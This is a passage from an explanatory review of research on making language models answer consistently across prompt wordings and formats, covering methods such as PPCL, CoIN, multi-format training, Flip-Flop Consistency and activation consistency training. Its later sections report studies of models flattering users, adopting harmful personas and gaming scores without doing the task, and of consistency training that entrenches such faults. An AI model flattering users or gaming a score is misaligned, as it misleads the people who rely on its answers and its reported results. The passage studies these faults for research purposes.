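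Sadrieh measured how much a model's score on each question varied across templates, counting only questions that the model could answer with at least one template. Merging roughly halved this variance on the two small models. It somewhat reduced the Llama's accuracy but not the Qwen's, and it did little to improve scores on the worst template overall. Of six especially unstable questions, the merged Llama answered four the same way under every template, including one that it got wrong every time.

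The advantage disappeared on the two 8B models. Sadrieh trained these with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and suspects that LoRA updates can't be compared weight by weight in the same way. Differences in model size could also have contributed.

### Two penalties that did not generalize

More elaborate methods add a term to the training loss that directly rewards similar behaviour across wordings. *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (2024) introduced one of these, PPCL. Let p and q be a model's output probabilities for two wordings of the same input, and let m be their average. The penalty is

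½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m),

where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The penalty is 0 if the two wordings give identical probabilities. If one wording gives "yes" a 90% chance and "no" 10%, and the other gives each 50%, the penalty is about 0.10.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, compare the model's internal states instead. Their method, CoIN, makes the states for two wordings of one example similar, and makes the states for different examples dissimilar. With a for the first similarity and b for the second, the penalty is

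−log[e^(a/τ) / (e^(a/τ) + Σ e^(b/τ))],

where τ is a setting and the sum covers the different examples. With τ = 0.05 and a single different example, the penalty is 0.13 if a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, and 2.13 if the values are swapped. CoIN raised accuracy on unseen wordings by an average of 2.5% over ordinary training on the same data, but the tasks in that test had appeared in training.

Sadrieh and Štefánik found that neither penalty reliably beat plain training on several templates when tested on unseen tasks. This resembles the DomainBed finding that special training rules rarely beat ordinary training on pooled images. Sadrieh and Štefánik then checked whether each penalty had at least changed the quantity it targeted.

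PPCL made language models steadier on familiar tasks. The table gives the average difference between a small Llama's output probabilities for different templates, using the same measure as the penalty.

| Training of Llama 3.2 1B | New examples of familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One template per dataset | 0.109 | 0.070 |
| All templates, shuffled | 0.032 | 0.084 |
| One template per batch | 0.033 | 0.080 |
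| PPCL | 0.024 | 0.088 |

On familiar tasks, varied templates alone removed most of the difference, so the penalty could reduce it only a little further. On unseen tasks, this model's outputs were less consistent with PPCL than with any other method. Varied templates reduced the difference on unseen tasks for the other three models, but by less than on familiar ones.

CoIN failed in a different way. At the end of the answer, where the penalty applies during training, it separated different examples very well even on unseen tasks, with an average gap of 0.74 to 0.79 between the two similarities, compared with at most 0.063 for any other method. But at the end of the prompt, where the model has to begin answering, CoIN's advantage shrank to 0.03 or less on the Qwen models, and on the Llama models it did worse than the best plain schedule.

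The penalty's design suggests why. Two wordings of one example share the same answer, while the contrasting examples have different answers. At the end of the answer, a model can therefore distinguish the two wordings from the contrasting examples by the answer alone, without representing the question any better. This would be the same kind of shortcut that the contrastive image networks used when they matched two crops by their background colour.

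Sadrieh tried to fix the problem by applying the penalty at the end of the prompt. On the two small models, the gap there rose from 0.21 and 0.08 to 0.61. But scores on unseen tasks didn't improve, and the Qwen model's scores fell by 4.4 points. Methods that produced more similar internal states tended to score better, but producing that similarity directly did not raise scores.

The penalties had some successes. CoIN had the best average score on the 8B Qwen and the best worst-template score on the 8B Llama. PPCL had the best accuracy at rating the listed answers on the 8B Llama. Sadrieh and Štefánik tuned the strength of PPCL's penalty on only two models and CoIN's on none, so better settings might help. They also tested only these two penalties, on models with at most 8 billion parameters and tasks with mostly short answers. Other forms of consistency training may do better. *Flip-Flop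 Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) reports gains on formats left out of training.

### Changing the form of the answer

In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) vary the kind of answer a question requires. They turned 11,842 multiple-choice questions into true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended questions, with three wordings of each. A model counts as solving a question in a given form if it gets at least two of the three wordings right. The table shows results for GLM4-9B, an open model, on questions not in its training data.

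| Fine-tuned on | Solved in at least one form | Solved in all four | Second as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.7% | 12.1% | 15.8% |
| Every question in all four forms | 92.2% | 19.6% | 21.3% |
| 30% in all four forms, chosen at random | 90.4% | 17.0% | 18.8% |
| 30% in all four forms, chosen for inconsistency | 90.2% | 17.8% | 19.7% |
| Multiple choice only, as much data as the 30% sets | 81.6% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

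The last row controls for extra training. More practice with multiple choice made the model better at multiple choice but no more consistent, so the gain in the other rows comes from variety rather than from extra training. In Llama 3.1 8B, training on all four forms doubled the share of questions solved in every form, from 6.7% to 13.4%.

The first column is easier to raise by luck than the second, because a model that guesses on true-or-false questions gets about half of them right. Of the questions that GLM4-9B could solve as fill-in-the-blank, it solved 49% in all four forms before training and 60% after. Some of the remaining inconsistency is not due to style, because a list of options gives help that an open question doesn't, as it would for a person who half remembers a fact.

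Liu and colleagues tested new questions but no new forms. They also tested on BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of difficult problems, where training on all four forms raised accuracy on open questions only slightly, from 23.4% to 24.6%. Training on multiple choice alone lowered it to 22.3%, but gave the best accuracy on multiple-choice and true-or-false problems.

Model size mattered at least as much as this training. Without fine-tuning, the 32B version of GLM4 solved 28.9% of its solvable questions in all four forms, a higher share than the 9B version did after full training. Training on all four forms raised the 32B version's figure to 33.3%.

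### What the variety costs

The training experiments differ in how far the test departs from the training data, and in how much extra work they require.

| | What varies in training | What is new in the test | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Wording, within one task | Wordings | Writing the prompts |
| Sadrieh and Štefánik | Wording and structure, over 48 datasets | Tasks and templates | About six times as many training examples |
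| Sadrieh's gradient merging | The same, with slightly fewer templates | Tasks and templates | About five times as many examples, and one gradient per template |
| Liu and colleagues | Form of the answer | Questions | 1.3 to 4 times as many examples |

Storing one gradient per template multiplies gradient memory by the number of templates, although Sadrieh spread that memory across several processors. An ordinary run with several templates took six to ten hours, using one processor for the small models and four for the 8B models.

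Training happens once, whereas solved examples add text to every prompt. Sadrieh and Štefánik compared the two by giving untrained models four solved examples in the same template as the question. With these examples, the 8B Qwen averaged 0.660, better than with single-template training (0.634) and close to the best trained version (0.673). The other three models did worse with the examples than with single-template training.

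Converting only some of the training questions to other forms can reduce the amount of training needed. Liu and colleagues converted the most inconsistent 10% of questions, which added 30% to the training set. The share of questions that GLM4-9B solved in all four forms rose from 12.1% to 16.8%, more than half of the gain from converting every question. On Llama 3.1 8B, choosing the questions this way had no consistent advantage over picking them at random.

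## Do penalties for inconsistent answers help further?

PPCL and CoIN belong to a larger family of methods called *consistency training*, which train a model to answer alike when only the framing or format of the input changes. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general objective as

minimize E[ d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) ) ].

Here x is an input, τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it, f is whatever the training compares, and d measures how far apart the two results are. E is the average over inputs and presentations.

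The formula doesn't specify which changes to make, what to compare or how to measure disagreement. PPCL compares a model's output probabilities for different wordings. Other methods compare its answers to prompts with and without a user's opinion, or compare its *activations*, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer.

The consistency penalty does not depend on the correct answer, so it needs no labels. However, a model that answers "B" to every question incurs no penalty, so most versions add a second loss or hold one side of the comparison fixed.

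### Matching answers or activations

Suppose a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which is 7. If the prompt adds that the user thinks it is 14, a model may agree with the user, even though it would have answered 7 otherwise. Researchers call this flattery, or sycophancy. One remedy, *bias-augmented consistency training*, has two steps:

1. Give the model the plain prompt and record its answer.
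2. Train the model to give that answer to the prompt that contains the user's opinion.

*Activation consistency training* compares the model's activations rather than its answers. It runs both prompts through the model and trains it to reduce the squared difference between their activations on the words they share, while holding the plain prompt's activations fixed.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, compared these two methods with two new variants. One variant matches the activations inside the model's feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. The other matches its attention weights, which set how much the model draws on each earlier word. They tested all four on several faults:

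- **Flattery.** The measure is how much more often a model picks a wrong answer when the prompt suggests it. The table gives the share of this bias that remained after training, averaged over five models.
- **Adopted personas.** A model that receives biographical facts about a historical or fictional figure may start to answer as that figure. The table shows how often a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters did so for harmful figures, and how safe its answers were, out of 100, when the facts described harmless ones.
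- **Frustration.** When a user keeps rejecting its answers without giving a reason, Gemma can produce replies that resemble distress. The table gives the share of such replies after 20 rounds.

| What the training matched | Flattery left | Harmful personas adopted | Safety with harmless personas | Distressed replies, open-ended requests | Distressed replies, puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 100% | 93% | 90 | 62.4% | 89.3% |
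| Answers | 78% | 0% | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| Activations | 4% | 39% | 96 | 89.6% | 86.7% |
| Feed-forward activations | 19% | 0% | 60 | 88.8% | 94.7% |
| Attention weights | 2% | 49% | 98 | 84.8% | 90.7% |

On these multiple-choice questions, matching internal states reduced flattery much more than matching answers did. A second test measures how often a model agrees with opinions in the prompt, where 50% would mean no flattery. The average rate on this test fell only from 90% to between 78% and 84%. Answer matching lowered the rate from 92% to 46% in one model, the 27B Gemma, but by at most 5 points in the other four.

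Answer matching was the best of the four methods at preventing personas. The training used facts about only one harmful figure, yet the model stopped adopting the persona of any of the 44 figures tested. Training on facts about Gandhi worked equally well, so the model had probably learned a general rule against adopting personas from biographical facts.

Matching activations did not reduce frustration. All three methods made distressed replies more common on open-ended requests. On puzzles, the share of distressed replies hardly changed, but the average distress score rose from 4.5 out of 10 to between 5.3 and 6.1, while answer matching lowered it to 0.5. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the comparison is ill-defined in this case. The plain prompt contains only the original question, so nothing in it corresponds to the rejected answers or the rejections.

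The three internal methods may also have failed together because they change a model in similar ways. In a smaller Gemma trained against flattery, they shifted activations in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.75 at one layer), while answer matching shifted them in a nearly unrelated direction.

In the frustration test, the target replies for answer matching came from the model's own response to the plain question, but another model sometimes rewrote them to suit the tone of the conversation. The result therefore doesn't come purely from training the model to match its own answers. Training on ordinary instructions can't explain the result, since that training lowered distressed replies on puzzles to 46.7% but raised them on open-ended requests to 78.4%.

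Making a model steady in one situation can make it less reliable in another. After a model was trained with answer matching to counter frustration, misleading arguments in the prompt biased its reasoning 14.4 points more than before. The training had rewarded calm cooperation in general, but an argument may deserve a reply, whereas a rejection without a reason carries little information.

The same training also strengthened or weakened the model's resistance to personas, depending on where the biographical facts appeared in the prompt. Its average safety score rose from 52.6 to 62.5 when the facts came before the question, but fell from 77.8 to 48.0 when they came after it.

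On harmful requests, the results varied between models, and no method helped all of them.

### Which version should the others follow?

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 with one wording and 0.5 with another. A penalty that pulls both towards their average brings them to 0.7, which improves the worse prediction but makes the better one less certain. *Anchor Invariance Regularization*, a method from May 2026, addresses this problem by giving more weight to prompts whose answers can be checked.

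When no answers can be checked, a majority vote can choose the target. Hejabi and colleagues use one in Flip-Flop Consistency, which works as follows:

1. Ask the same question in every available format.
2. If more than half the answers agree, treat the majority answer as correct. Otherwise, skip the question.
3. Train the model to give that answer in every format.
4. Pull the output probabilities of the remaining formats towards those of the formats that chose the majority answer most confidently.

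They measure agreement as the chance that two formats picked at random give the same answer. For V formats, of which n_c give answer c, this is

P = Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [V(V − 1)].

If seven of ten formats give "yes" and three give "no", P is (42 + 6)/90, or 0.53. If all ten give "yes", P is 1, even if "yes" is wrong.

Hejabi and colleagues tested the method on 11 datasets with 4 to 15 formats each. The table shows the average change in points for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. The comparison method in the first row pulls the model's answers in pairs of formats towards each other, without a vote.

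| Training | Agreement | F1 score | Standard deviation of F1 across formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise matching | −0.38 | +1.40 | −0.47 |
| Majority answer only (steps 1 to 3) | +11.68 | +8.36 | −3.05 |
| Flip-Flop Consistency | +11.62 | +8.94 | −3.29 |

Nearly all the gain comes from training on the majority answer. The extra matching in step 4 adds about half a point to the F1 score but does not improve agreement. Pairwise matching, which treats the answers from every format as equally good training targets, helped very little.

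A vote helps only if the model is usually right. If five wordings gave independent answers that were each right 70% of the time, the majority would be right 84% of the time. If each were right only 30% of the time, the majority would be right just 16% of the time. (Real wordings share errors, so the effect is weaker.)

On a dataset about word meanings, where the majority answers were especially unreliable, agreement rose from 85.0% to 87.0%, but the F1 score fell from 11.5 to 10.0. In a small Llama model, agreement on the same dataset rose by nearly 6 points while F1 fell by more than 5.

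Hejabi and colleagues also tested formats left out of training, using four datasets on whether one sentence follows from another. They held back five formats from each and trained on five others, or on ten where enough were available. Both accuracy and agreement improved on the unseen formats. Training on more formats usually helped further, although results on one dataset were slightly worse with ten than with five.

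The gains also carried over to other datasets. Across 80 pairings of a training dataset with a different test dataset, the F1 score rose in 74 and agreement rose in 64. This is better evidence of generalization than PPCL and CoIN produced, but it comes from one 3B model and tasks with a fixed list of answers.

The choice of target matters even when a model outputs only a score. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) studied safety classifiers, which judge whether a language model's reply is safe. One classifier gave 0.98 to "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" and 0.41 to another polite refusal. The researchers trained such classifiers to give every paraphrase of a reply the same score.

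Training towards the average score made the labels steadier, partly by pushing scores towards "safe". Accuracy on a standard test fell by 0.7% for the larger classifiers and 1.3% for the smaller ones. Pinneri and Louizos therefore chose the target according to how the scores were distributed. Suppose five paraphrases score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.95. The average is 0.40, but most of the scores are low and two are much higher, so their rule uses the lower quartile, 0.15, as the target. The rule raised accuracy by 2.8% for the larger classifiers and 2.4% for the smaller ones.

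They also tested styles absent from training, such as legalese and pirate talk, with mixed results. For the larger Llama Guard, the share of replies whose label changed after paraphrasing fell when the original reply had a low or middling safety score, but rose from 6.5% to 10.0% when the score was high.

### Invariance beyond pictures

Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) tested invariant risk minimization (IRM) more directly on language in *IRM – when it works and when it doesn't*. They used natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and moved in stages from an artificial dataset with an artificial bias to natural data with natural biases. In the natural setting, IRM did only slightly better than ordinary training, and its advantage depended on the size of the dataset and on how common and strong the bias was.

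*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies counterfactual invariance, the requirement that changing a nuisance leave the answer unchanged, to language models. The team made 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. It should not affect cooking instructions, but it should affect a list of notable female or male filmmakers. In the terms used for images, the same word can be style in one prompt and content in another.

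The experiment started with a 4B Qwen model fine-tuned on 10,000 prompts that mentioned no people. Further training with *reinforcement learning*, in which a second model (the reward model) scores the first model's answers, made the answers more helpful but also widened the differences between groups.

The reward model was part of the cause. It scored answers higher when they had been written for the group named in the prompt, which trains a model to treat groups differently. It also scored identical answers higher when the prompt described a white person (in 69.0% of the race comparisons) or a man (in 73.8% of the gender comparisons). This constant bonus has no effect on the training, which compares answers only with others to the same prompt.

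Demir and colleagues first tried penalizing differences between the two prompts' next-word probabilities. This worked well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests but poorly on open-ended answers. Paired answers began alike and then diverged, often with added phrases about race or gender. The penalty also discourages harmless differences, such as "she" in one answer and "he" in the other.

Their best method compares scores instead of words. Let x and x′ be the two prompts, y and y′ their answers, and r the reward. Let τ swap the demographic words in an answer, so that "she" becomes "he" and so on. The penalty is

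½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])².

The first term measures whether the answers written for a man, once reworded to refer to a woman, score as well as the answers written for a woman. Both sets are scored under the same prompt, so any constant bonus for that prompt cancels out.

Three language models acting as judges rated this method the highest of those tested for even treatment in open-ended answers. However, it only slowed the growth of bias. The starting model was more even-handed than any of them, but it was unhelpful. The penalty also compares only average scores, so two groups could receive different advice that the reward model rates equally highly.

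### Agreement is not correctness

Consistency training can also make a fault more stable. Africa and Mani tested this by fine-tuning models to have a known fault, applying consistency training, and measuring the fault again. They used seven methods and seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows how often the fault became less common.

| Fault | Share of runs in which it decreased |
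|---|---|
| Broad misbehaviour learned from narrow bad examples | 72% |
| Getting a high score without doing the task | 63% |
| Reliance on a spurious correlation | 50% |
| Flattery | 25% |

The test for spurious correlation used restaurant reviews in which mentions of ambiance went with particular ratings during training, and the link was reversed during testing. Consistency training had no systematic effect. A likely reason is that most of the methods compared repeated samples, answer formats or revised drafts, and none of these changes removes the word "ambiance" from a review. A model can give perfectly consistent answers across such changes while still using the word, and the same is true of augmentation that leaves the word in place.

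Flattery usually increased. Activation matching raised the rate of flattering answers by an average of 18.8 points, and answer matching by 10.0. These results seem to conflict with those of Gautam and colleagues, who started with ordinary chat models, which usually answer the plain prompt without flattery. Africa and Mani had already trained their models to flatter, so the answers used as targets were often flattering.

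Consistency training raised flattery by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction tuning, but made almost no difference in the instruction-tuned versions. Africa and Mani recommend reducing such stable faults before applying consistency training, and testing again afterwards.

They suspect that the method suppresses faults that vary from answer to answer and strengthens those that take the same form each time. Flattering answers followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while attempts to game a score varied widely, from repeating questions to guessing the test cases. The explanation fits these two faults, but they proposed it after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested on faults chosen in advance.

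Some of the benefit may have little to do with consistency. As a control, Africa and Mani fine-tuned each model on a single answer it had generated for each prompt, without comparing or selecting answers. This reduced score-gaming in 70% of runs and broad misbehaviour in 80%, about as often as the methods that select or revise answers, but left flattery almost unchanged. Answer and activation matching reduced score-gaming by about 50 points on average, compared with 7 for the control, so this kind of fine-tuning alone can't account for their effect.

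Researchers therefore need to check accuracy separately when agreement across prompt formats improves. The choice of formats also matters, because the penalty cannot detect a fault common to all of them.

### Keeping what several answers share

Lopez-Paz proposes a different use of invariance, in which each environment is a context for asking a question, such as a profession, a framing or a language. The procedure is:

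1. Ask the model which perspectives or nuisance factors could change the answer to a question.
2. Ask the question from each of those perspectives.
3. Give the model all the answers and ask what they have in common.
4. Keep the common part, or decline to answer if there is none.

For a set of medical symptoms, the perspectives might be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. This procedure keeps only what all three answers support, which could be a recommended blood test but no diagnosis, whereas a majority vote would pick the most frequent diagnosis. With too many perspectives, the answers could have nothing useful in common.

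Lopez-Paz argues that language models may suit this approach better than the image classifiers IRM was designed for. A classifier returns only a label, but a language model can also write out its reasoning. If it calls a bird a waterbird because there is water in the picture, a reader can see the spurious link, as long as the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

The proposal's optional last step, training the model on the common answer, would expose it to Africa and Mani's objection. Lopez-Paz acknowledges the related limit that changing the perspective can't reveal an error that runs through a model's entire training data. Finding such errors would take other models, outside documents or real-world experiments. The proposal is a sketch without experiments, so there is no evidence yet on whether it gives more accurate answers than a majority vote.
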